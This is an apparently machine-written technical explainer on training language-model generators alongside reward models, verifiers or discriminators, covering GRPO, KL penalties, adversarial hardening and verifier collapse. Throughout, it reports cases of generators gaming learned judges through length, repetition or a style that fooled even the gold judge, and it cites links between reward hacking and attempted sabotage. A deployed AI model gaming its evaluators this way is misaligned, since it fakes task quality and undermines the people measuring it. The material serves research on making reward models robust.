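# Training a generator and its reward model against each other: methods, stability and the risk of mutual escalation

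## What it means to train a reward model alongside a generator

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is very often a second neural network, called the reward model. Developers commonly train the reward model first and then freeze it, so the scoring stays fixed while the language model learns. In co-training, both models keep learning in the same run, either in alternation or together, so the scoring changes while the language model is learning from it.

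Papers call the model that writes the text the policy, the student or the generator, depending on the field they come from. "Generator" is the plainest of these terms. The second model may be a verifier, which judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct, a discriminator, which distinguishes the generator's outputs from those of people or a stronger model, or a critic, which points out faults in an output. Any of them counts as a reward model once its output is used to train the generator.

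### Learning from a score

*RL Tango* (2025), a paper on training a generator and a verifier together, describes text generation in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus what the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the language model, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the simplest setting, the model receives a single number, the reward, once the answer is complete. Training aims to raise the average reward over many prompts and sampled answers.

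For some tasks a short program can supply the number, by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running unit tests on a piece of code. No program can grade a letter of condolence. For tasks like that, developers collect pairs of answers along with a person's choice between them, and fit a reward model r using the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this formula the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

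1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If r gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting r until such predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The fitted r returns a score for any text, including kinds of text that nobody compared.

The generator then needs a way to learn from a bare number. Write π(y) for the probability that the generator gives to an answer y. The average score is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all possible answers. The slope of π(y), as the generator's parameters change, equals π(y) times the slope of log π(y). So the slope of the average score is itself an average, taken over answers that the current generator samples ("on-policy" answers, in the jargon), of

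r(y) × slope of log π(y)

This is the policy gradient. In practice, it means sampling some answers, raising the probability of each in proportion to its score, and repeating. Because the score is only a multiplier, the method doesn't require differentiating r or knowing how it works, so r can be a unit test, a human rating or a neural network.

Learning from raw scores is noisy. If every answer to an easy prompt earns a 1, the update rule pushes all of them up, which achieves nothing. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the generator's expected score on that prompt. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the generator, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not need this network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt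 and uses their mean reward as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If a model gives four answers to one maths problem and only the first and last are correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes every token of the first and fourth answers more likely and every token of the other two less likely. (Software that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 gets ±0.87 instead, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.) If only one of the four had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. Because each advantage depends on the other answers to the same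 prompt, practitioners tend to sample many answers per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

This arithmetic can cause two problems when the scorer is a learned model. When all four answers get the same score, every deviation is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group, so a verifier that has collapsed into always answering "incorrect" provides no signal. The division also removes the scale of the differences: scores of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 produce the same +1, −1, −1, +1 as before. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that group normalization can magnify negligible score differences in this way, so that an image generator overfits to them. The formula is not specific to images, so the same problem could occur with other kinds of output.

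### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

A reward model's score is a proxy reward for what the developers want, and the gold reward is their trusted measure of it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without doing the intended task any better. Wang and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Early in training, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality. Harder optimization moves the generator toward kinds of output that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where the score follows surface features instead.

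Reward hacking often takes mundane forms. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists response length and word choice among the usual shortcuts. In Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, a model that accompanies a live melody learned to repeat a few safe chords, because its reward measured harmony and repetition is harmonious. But *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, cites evidence that models which learn to hack rewards in real training environments can go on to misbehave more widely, up to attempted sabotage.

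In a controlled experiment, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that the proxy and gold rewards diverged. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and had it grade roughly 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9. They then trained much smaller judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those grades, and used them as frozen reward models for three different generators. Most of the generators eventually earned the full 9 from the judge that trained them, but all of them ended in severe reward hacking, and their scores from the gold judge had started to fall. With larger judges, the gold score generally peaked higher and fell later, but it fell with every size of judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge had scored about 88 on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge,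 so a high test score gave little protection against reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues found that generators trained against a second batch of judges, which wrote out their reasoning before giving a grade, had learned a style of answer that deceived the gold judge as well. The gold scores had kept climbing, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the outputs. The same style also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where a small 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against a much stronger baseline. A gold reward is reliable only until the generator learns to game it too, which complicates almost every experiment in this area that uses a model for final grading.

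The usual defence leaves the judge alone and restrains the generator. Developers keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the generator for moving away from it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(generator ‖ reference)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and β a number that sets the price. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the generator's own outputs, of the log of the ratio between the probability the generator gives an output and the probability the reference gives it. Software can estimate it token by token. If the generator now gives some token a probability of 0.8 where the reference gave 0.2, the log ratio is log 4, about 1.39. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, that token costs about 0.055 of reward.

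The penalty keeps the generator near text on which the reward model is more likely to be accurate, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate elsewhere. The evidence that it prevents reward hacking is weak. Liu and colleagues added it and hacking still occurred, and Wu and colleagues found it insufficient in the music setting. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from a different restraint, which steers training toward flat regions of the objective, where small changes to the generator's parameters barely change the reward. The reward model is also more accurate in these regions.

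The alternative to a fixed reward model is to keep updating it while the generator trains. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of this. After each round, its iterative variant built new training data for the reward model from the generator's latest answers, mixed in 10% of older data, and continued training the reward model before the next round. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the field as moving in this direction because a reward model fitted to fixed data becomes unreliable once the generator drifts away from that data.

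### The discriminator

The idea of training a judge against the thing it judges comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one network to produce images from random noise and a second, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image came from the training set and not from the first network. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. The discriminator D adjusts itself to raise the quantity

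(average of log D over real examples) + (average of log(1 − D) over generated outputs)

and the generator adjusts itself to lower it. Training alternates between the two. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step for each generator step, mainly because that was cheapest.

It is possible to work out what a perfect discriminator would answer. Pick one particular output. Let p be its share among the real examples and q its share among the generator's outputs. The discriminator has to settle on a single number D for this output, and the output contributes

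p log D + q log(1 − D)

to the quantity above. The slope of this expression with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D). Setting the slope to zero gives p(1 − D) = qD, and therefore

D∗ = p / (p + q)

The expression curves downward everywhere between 0 and 1, so this point is the maximum. Suppose the output makes up 30% of the examples and 10% of what the generator produces. Then D∗ = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. We can check this by counting. Among 1,000 examples and 1,000 generated outputs, 300 copies are from the examples and 100 are from the generator, so a copy drawn at random is real three times out of four.

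The formula also shows the effect of continued updating. When D is 0.75, training pushes the generator to produce this output more often. If the output's frequency rises from 10% to 30%, an updated discriminator lowers its score to 0.5. If the frequency rises to 60%, D∗ falls to 0.33 and the output becomes a poor choice. A frozen discriminator would keep scoring the output at 0.75 however often it appeared, and the generator's best response would be to produce only the highest-scoring output. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with updating, in the ideal case, the generator ends up reproducing the examples' distribution exactly and D equals 1/2 everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, discriminators see a finite sample and long texts almost never repeat, so D has to estimate p and q from similarities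 between texts.

The ratio p / (p + q) also doesn't measure quality. A perfect discriminator gives a high score to whatever is more common among the examples than among the generated outputs, including mistakes. A score of D = 1/2 is ambiguous because a perfect discriminator gives it to the outputs of a perfect generator, but an untrained discriminator might give it to anything.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, brought the scheme into reinforcement learning. They had recordings of an expert controlling simulated bodies and no reward function. Their discriminator learned to separate the expert's actions from the learner's, and its output became the learner's training signal, with the two updates alternating. On the harder of their nine control tasks the method nearly always reached at least 70% of expert performance. (Readers who go to the original should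 know that Ho and Ermon reverse the labels, so that a high D marks the learner's behaviour and counts as a cost.)

In an image generator, the discriminator's gradient can pass back through the image to the generator, indicating how to change each pixel slightly to make the image look more real. Text can't be adjusted slightly in this way because, as *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out, the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to a small change in the current one. Sampling a token is also a discrete choice, so the gradient can't pass through it. *SeqGAN* therefore uses a policy gradient, which avoids this problem by using the discriminator's score only as a multiplier. It treats the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score on the finished text as its reward. To score a partial text, it has the generator complete the text several times and averages the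 discriminator's scores.

Researchers must still choose how to turn D into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) describes several options, all functions of log(p/q), which is the value an ideal discriminator computes just before converting its output to a probability. One common choice is −log(1 − D), which rises from 0.69 to 1.39 to 4.61 as D goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.99, so it rewards the most convincing outputs much more than the rest. Another is log D, which rises from −0.69 to −0.29 to −0.01 over the same range, so it barely separates good outputs from very good ones and mostly penalizes obvious fakes.

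### What the second model earns its reward for

Any score can serve as the generator's reward, so co-trained systems differ mostly in how they train the model that produces the score. Some reward that model for agreeing with known answers. *RL Tango* rewards its verifier when its verdict matches the answer key, and gives it no reward for defeating the generator. When the generator solves a problem and the verifier calls the solution correct, both receive a reward, and in principle both could score perfectly on every problem. The two models are therefore not opponents, even though they train against each other's outputs. The answer key is the anchor, an outside source of truth that neither model can change.

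Other systems reward the second model, called a discriminator, for telling generated outputs from examples, which serve as the anchor. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains one to tell a student model's responses from those of the teacher it is learning to imitate. In its pure form this is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Practical versions often depart from this slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that a poor generator learns almost nothing from log(1 − D), which is nearly flat when the discriminator confidently rejects its outputs, so they suggested having the generator maximize log D instead. This keeps the same fixed point, but the game is no longer zero-sum. Wu and colleagues depart further by rewarding their accompaniment model for harmony as well as realism, so it can gain without the discriminator losing.

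The remaining systems reward a model for finding faults or for producing errors that a judge misses. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic reads the generator's response and names one criterion that it may fail to meet. An external validator, such as a program that runs a proposed test case, returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. That result is used to train both the critic and the generator, which have opposing goals. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead trains one model to corrupt correct reasoning steps in ways that a reward model will accept, while the reward model learns to classify steps accurately. The paper calls the corrupting model a generator, but it is used only to train the reward model.

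Games of this kind need an independent check that the errors are real, because otherwise a model could win by making harmless edits and calling them errors. *SPC* (2025), which pits a "sneaky generator" against a critic, has another language model finish the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. *SPC* uses the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does.

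A single system can also combine cooperative and competitive payoffs. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a model that has solved a problem receives a criticism from either a helpful critic, which points out an error in a wrong solution, or a misleading critic, which invents an error in a correct one. The solver shares an interest with the helpful critic and competes with the misleading one, and it has to recheck its own reasoning to tell which one it is facing.

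These designs are all meant to let the reward model close loopholes as the generator finds them, which Wang and colleagues describe as an evaluator that keeps repairing its own blind spots. The risk is mutual escalation, in which each model keeps getting better at beating the other while quality, measured independently of both, stalls or falls.

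## Deciding whether to keep updating the reward model

Developers can freeze a reward model before the run or update it throughout. They can also attack it before the run, retrain it on whatever fooled it, and then freeze it. Few experiments compare these options under matched conditions. Two experiments directly compare a frozen reward model with an updated one, but in different settings, one grading maths solutions and the other imitating a stronger chatbot.

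### How much retraining should help

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a rough prediction. The paper measures how far reinforcement learning has moved the generator by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. With one frozen reward model, the gold score follows

d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants estimated from experiments. The α part raises the gold score in proportion to the distance. The β part drags it down more and more as d grows, so the score rises, peaks and falls.

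Now suppose that developers split the same distance into k rounds and train a fresh reward model at the start of each. If every new reward model is as good around the current generator as the first one was around the original, each round contributes (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds β × d × log k to the gold score. Because of the logarithm, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The gold score peaks at d = k × e^(α/β − 1), so with four rounds the generator could move four times as far as with one before the score turned down. According to the paper, the formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. Retraining also doesn't reduce the losses already included in α, such as those from noise in the scores.

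In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated reward model updates on small models. Their generator had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, they sampled new pairs of answers from the latest generator, labelled them with the gold model, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most variants of the method improved little after the third. Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked far better than using only the latest ones.

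Wolf and colleagues also varied where the generator started each round. Resetting it to its original state was safe but discarded whatever it had learned. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Continuous co-training never resets the generator, so a correction to the reward model may come too late to undo behavior the generator has already learned.

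### Updating a verifier at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares frozen and updated verifiers on maths problems with known answers. It starts with Math-Verify, a rule-based checker that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the answer key. On a benchmark of labelled solutions, the checker accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But the benchmark contained 549 correct solutions, so the checker's recall was only 63%. It tends to reject correct answers in formats it can't parse.

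To get a more flexible reward, Hong and colleagues trained VerifyRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that reads the problem, the reference answer and the generator's solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. It judged 89% of the benchmark solutions correctly, against 80% for the checker. Their method, Cooper, then updates both models in each training step:

1. The generator writes 16 solutions to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the generator.
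2. The software picks at random one solution that the rule-based checker accepted. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution into a plausible one with a wrong answer. If the checker doesn't reject the result, the assistant tries again. This is the negative example.
4. VerifyRM learns to score the positive above the negative, using the Bradley–Terry loss. If no valid pair exists for a problem, VerifyRM skips it.

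The assistant is a copy of the untrained generator, so that it brings in no outside knowledge.

Making negatives by corrupting solutions that the checker has already accepted mostly keeps the checker's mistakes out of VerifyRM. Using the generator's own rejected solutions would be simpler, but the checker rejected 738 solutions on the benchmark and 204 of those were right, so VerifyRM would learn the checker's mistakes. The drawback of corrupting accepted solutions is that the negatives are not the generator's own exploits. If the generator finds a phrase that earns a high score whatever the answer, the wrong solutions containing that phrase never enter the update as negatives.

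The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in percent, recomputed from the individual scores.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated VerifyRM (Cooper) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen verifier, the average reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 of the Qwen run, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, collapsed. With an updated verifier, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

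The paper understates how much Qwen's scores fell after training with the frozen verifier. It gives the average as 38.91, but the five scores in that row average 29.17. Training therefore lowered the average by about 25 points, not the 16 that the paper describes. The text also reports that MATH500 accuracy fell to just below 52%, but the table lists 29.7. The Llama averages are correct and also show a large fall.

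The experiment is good evidence against training for long on this frozen verifier, but only slight evidence for co-training where a decent checker exists. Cooper's advantage over the checker alone is 0.54 points on Qwen and 0.50 on Llama, and the checker was slightly ahead on one of the five benchmarks for each model. The table gives no measure of variation between training runs. Anyone with an answer key already has the checker, which needs no second model and no assistant.

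It's unclear why the updates worked. VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy stayed close to 89.7% throughout, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But the generator exploited the frozen copy, which had nearly the same accuracy, so this benchmark doesn't measure whatever made the difference. It's also hard to tell whether the verifier needed fresh examples or just more examples, because there was no control in which VerifyRM was trained on the same kind of corrupted solutions before the run and then frozen. The KL penalty was also very small, at 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so little else was restraining the generator in the frozen run.

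### Updating a discriminator that people can read

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, to chatbot answers, which have no answer key. Despite the title, GPT-5.1 rather than humans wrote the 4,000 example responses, half of them for adults and half for children. The generator was Qwen2.5-3B.

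The method, PARED, uses a discriminator simple enough to inspect. It reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a fixed 27-billion-parameter model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic regression estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration from these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products (44 terms in all). The reward is log D. Each audience has its own discriminator.

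In the online version, the software refits the regression with every new batch of responses. It gives half the weight to the original data and half to responses from the last 30 steps and their matching demonstrations. The frozen version keeps the initial fit. Both runs in each pair have the same generator starting point and training budget.

The contrast between the frozen and updated discriminators was largest when the generator had already been trained to reproduce the demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). Mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens with the frozen discriminator, and from 553 to 648 with the updated one. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens.

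The frozen discriminator's coefficients help explain this. For adults, they were +2.57 for length (in units of 2,048 tokens) and +2.75 for squared length. Leaving aside interactions with other features, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.36 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of being a demonstration by more than ten. Because both coefficients are positive, these terms keep raising the score even when responses are far longer than a typical demonstration. By the end, a demonstration outscored one of the generator's responses only about 8% of the time with the frozen discriminator, compared with 54%, close to chance, when the discriminator was updated.

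A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained generators' answers with those of the original Qwen model. The table shows how often it preferred the trained generator, excluding ties.

| Generator's starting point | Length among the features? | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
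| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone scored 79.0%, so reinforcement learning against the frozen discriminator made the generator worse. But updating the discriminator made a large difference in only one of the four rows. Generators that started from the original model never developed the length problem, and in a head-to-head comparison the version trained against the updated discriminator won 53.4% of the time, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. Once Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, freezing worked almost as well as updating.

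A developer who had read the reward model's coefficients could have deleted one feature and frozen the rest. That is rarely possible, because most reward models are neural networks with no short list of features to read. Even with such a list, the developer would have to guess which feature the generator was going to exploit. Updating the reward model corrected the problem without anyone having to identify it. A frozen discriminator also led to reward hacking in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where the discriminator was a full language model.

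PARED has a mixed record as an alignment method. Applied after fine-tuning, it scored 85.8%, compared with 82.0% for direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and 73.8% for rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. But with Gemma 3-4B as the generator, PARED scored 61.8% and rewarding the average scored 75.9%. On a different set of prompts with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED beat fine-tuning alone by at least ten points.

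All these comparisons rely on one judge model, and the confidence intervals reflect the number of test prompts, not variation between training runs. Closer imitation of the demonstrations does not explain the gains after fine-tuning. In the Qwen run that scored 85.8%, the responses were further from the demonstrations at the end than at the start, measured on the eight features together.

### Hardening the reward model before the run

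Developers can look for exploits in advance instead of correcting them as they appear. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. Their adversary earns a high reward for an answer that the target reward model scores above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, but that another reward model scores very low. This strong disagreement suggests that the target is wrong. The researchers then pair each answer that fools the target with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as better, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

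The adversary exposed faults in three well-regarded reward models. One with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, one with 340 billion to answers without punctuation, and a third to long texts with gibberish in the middle. Human raters agreed that the adversary's answer was the worse one in 79% to 100% of the pairs they checked, depending on the model.

When Bukharin and colleagues used an adversarially trained reward model for reinforcement learning, the generator stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, but its peak quality was only slightly higher. Adding much more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final generator worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too alike. The search also misses the kinds of answers that both reward models overrate, because the adversary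 isn't rewarded for producing them.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, hardened reward models using damaged versions of existing answers, without training an adversary. They scrambled characters and words, swapped tokens chosen using the reward model's gradient, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Training penalized the reward model whenever a damaged answer scored above the clean original. They also trained it to withstand small disturbances to its internal representation of the words.

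Tamber and colleagues then froze the hardened models and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B. An AI judge slightly preferred the resulting generator to one trained with an ordinary reward model, by 46.3% to 42.6% with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and by 46.1% to 39.9% with 0.02; the rest were ties. Both differences were statistically significant. The generators trained on hardened reward models also tended to drift less from the starting model. Tamber and colleagues interpret this as reduced reward hacking, which is plausible, but they did not track a gold score during training to see whether it peaked later or stopped falling.

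The hardening was far from complete, and hardening against one kind of attack often did little against another. In tests on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter reward model, a search that replaced words with plausible alternatives could still raise a bad answer's score above a good one's 97% of the time, compared with 99% before hardening. The search needed 83 edits on average, up from 49. Inserting a random sentence, by contrast, almost never raised a score any more.

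*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports a more pessimistic result from hardening a reward model with exploits found in an actual training run. The researchers first trained a counselling chatbot against a reward model built on about 30,000 preference pairs, and collected 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions in one reply. They then built about 15,000 new pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of these habits, retrained the reward model on all the pairs, and started the chatbot's training again. Reward hacking returned, mostly through different habits. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, 78.5% and 78.6%.

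This doesn't contradict Bukharin and colleagues, who measured how long training could continue before quality suffered. Hardening can postpone the decline without preventing it. None of the three papers compares its hardened reward model with one that keeps updating during training, so nobody can yet rank the two approaches directly.

Dynalize, the counselling researchers' solution, keeps the reward model frozen and updates a list of penalties. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may add a description of one suspicious pattern to the list. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. At the end of training, the counselling chatbot scored 3.84 on an outside benchmark, compared with 3.39 when trained with the reward model alone.

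The scores on story writing were 60.8 and 56.0. Without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. People can read a list of penalties more easily than a change in a network's weights. But the list can only include habits that have already appeared and that another language model recognizes as bad.

### What should decide the choice

Whether to keep updating the reward model depends mostly on the source of correction. Every update needs examples judged by someone or something outside the two models. Cooper uses an answer key, PARED uses demonstrations, and the experiments by Wolf and colleagues use fresh preference labels. Wang and colleagues warn that without this outside judgment, the generator and its evaluator can adapt to each other until both rely on the same shortcuts. A team that has a fixed set of preference labels and can't afford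 more is probably better off hardening the reward model, freezing it and stopping the generator's training early.

A team with an answer key and a good checker may not need a learned reward model at all. Co-training makes the most sense when the team has some outside evidence of what a good answer is, but that evidence is incomplete. For example, the team might have a checker that misses more than a third of correct solutions, or a set of good answers with no grades.

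Freezing the reward model suits a short run. Just before its collapse at step 120, the frozen run in Hong and colleagues' experiment had reached about 58% on MATH500, level with Cooper's final score, so stopping there would have lost nothing on that benchmark. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the frozen reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall. A team that can regularly test its generator against a trustworthy measure can gain a lot from a frozen reward model. For a long run, or one that nobody can check very often, updating or hardening the reward model at least leaves more room for error.

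The compute needed to update a reward model varies too much between methods for a general rule. In PARED, refitting the 44-term logistic regression takes almost no computation, but a 27-billion-parameter model still has to score every response. Cooper requires training a second language model and running a third to write negatives. Bukharin and colleagues put ordinary training at 224 GPU-hours and their method, with two rounds of hardening, at 672. Hardening happens before the run, though, so several runs can use the same hardened reward model, while updating takes extra compute in every run. Strengthening the KL penalty takes less compute than any of these methods, and the experiments on VARL, which pairs a discriminator with a task reward, include a comparison with this option.

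Updating the reward model also makes a run harder to follow. A score of 0.5 from a frozen reward model means the same thing at step 50 and step 500, so developers can compare checkpoints, repeat the run and examine the reward model beforehand. They lose all of these abilities when the reward model is updated. Cooper's average reward hovered around 0.5 while the generator's accuracy improved, so someone watching only the reward would have concluded that the generator was not improving. Teams that update the reward model therefore need a separate measure of quality from the start. They should probably also start updating early, because generators in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

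## Training a verifier from known answers

When developers have an answer key, they can compare a solution's final answer with it to see both whether the generator solved the problem and whether a verifier was right to pass or fail the solution. They could also skip the verifier and reward the generator directly, which worked almost as well in Hong and colleagues' experiment. But this check covers only the final answer. If a solution goes wrong at the ninth of twelve steps, a reward of 0 makes all twelve less likely. If every sampled solution to a hard problem is wrong, the generator learns nothing. Several methods therefore train a verifier on final answers and then use it to score the reasoning that precedes them.

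### Spreading one label over many tokens

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built an early system of this kind, called PRIME. Its reward model is itself a language model, which starts as a copy of the generator. The reward for each token is

β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under a fixed reference model)

with β = 0.05. A token to which the reward model gives a probability of 0.5 and the reference 0.25 earns 0.05 × log 2, about 0.035. Because the log of a product is the sum of the logs, the token rewards add up to β times the log ratio for the whole solution. Training adjusts the reward model until that total predicts whether the final answer is right. Nobody has to label individual steps.

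After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, against 36.9% for a run that rewarded outcomes alone. Cui and colleagues also tried a reward model first trained on 500,000 extra solutions. It began the run good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, then got worse as the generator changed if they froze it, but improved if they kept updating it. But the plain copy with no extra training led to a better generator than either version, perhaps because it had learned only from the generator's own outputs.

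PRIME's weakness is how it divides credit among tokens. Training constrains only the total reward, so a token can receive reward merely because it appears more often in correct solutions.

### How RL Tango scores each step

*RL Tango* replaces the probability ratios with a verifier that writes out its judgments. The generator is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier is Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that starts out weaker at maths but accepts longer inputs. The verifier sees the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer. It comments on each step, marks the step "correct" or "incorrect", and ends with a verdict on the whole solution.

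The generator's update then runs as follows:

1. The software compares the final answer with the key and gives the solution an outcome reward of 1 or 0.
2. Each of the solution's K steps receives +1/K if the verifier marked it correct and −1/K if not.
3. The outcome rewards of the five solutions to a problem go through the usual GRPO normalization, which gives each solution an outcome advantage.
4. The step rewards of all five solutions go into one pool, which the software normalizes in the same way. A token's step advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and every later one.
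5. The final advantage is (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage.

Suppose a token has an outcome advantage of +1 and a step advantage of −2. The blended advantage is 0.70 when α is 0.1 and 0.997 when α is 0.001, so at the smaller α the verifier's negative step advantage has almost no effect.

Dividing by K is meant to stop the generator from gaining by writing more or fewer steps, but it doesn't fully prevent this. If the verifier approves every step of a two-step solution and a four-step one, the rewards are 0.5 twice and 0.25 four times, so each solution totals 1. But the pool's mean is 0.33 and its standard deviation is about 0.12, so the formula gives the first token of the short solution a step advantage of +2.8 and the first token of the long one −2.8. Without the division, all six rewards would equal 1 and neither solution would gain on the other. The generator therefore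 has a reason to write fewer steps when the verifier approves most of them and more steps when it rejects most of them, although a small α keeps the effect small.

The verifier also learns by GRPO, from several verdicts on the same solution. It receives a reward of 1 when its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. The step judgments aren't rewarded directly. Training on verdicts is meant to improve them too, on the assumption that careful judgments lead to correct verdicts.

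That link can fail, as in the paper's example from a toy task where the generator has to join the last letters of a list of words. The generator gave "d" as the last letter of both "overflown" and "forgotten". The verifier marked both steps incorrect but then judged the solution correct. This wrong verdict would receive no reward for correctness. If other verdicts on the same solution scored higher, the update would make the accurate step judgments less likely, along with the wrong verdict.

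### Why verifiers collapse

Early in training, a generator gets most problems wrong. Suppose a batch contains 240 wrong solutions and 16 right ones. A verifier that labels everything "incorrect" matches the answer key on 240 of the 256 solutions, or 93.75%. A verifier that examines the solutions and judges 80% of each kind correctly scores only 80%. In *RL Tango*, the verifier quickly learned to label everything "incorrect" when trained with the ordinary GRPO advantage.

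GRPO also makes it hard for the verifier to recover from the collapse. Once every verdict on a given solution is "incorrect", all the verdicts earn the same reward for correctness, so that part of the advantage is zero. The collapse also harms the generator's training, because a verifier in this state is unlikely to give useful judgments of individual steps.

The remedy multiplies each verifier advantage by a weight proportional to one over the square root of the number of solutions of the same kind, right or wrong. In the example, each right solution gets a weight of 1/√16 = 0.25 and each wrong one 1/√240 ≈ 0.065. The total weight is then 240/√240 ≈ 15.5 for the wrong solutions and 16/√16 = 4 for the right ones, which cuts the imbalance from 15:1 to about 3.9:1. The constant answer now gets 79.5% of the total weight, slightly less than the 80% verifier.

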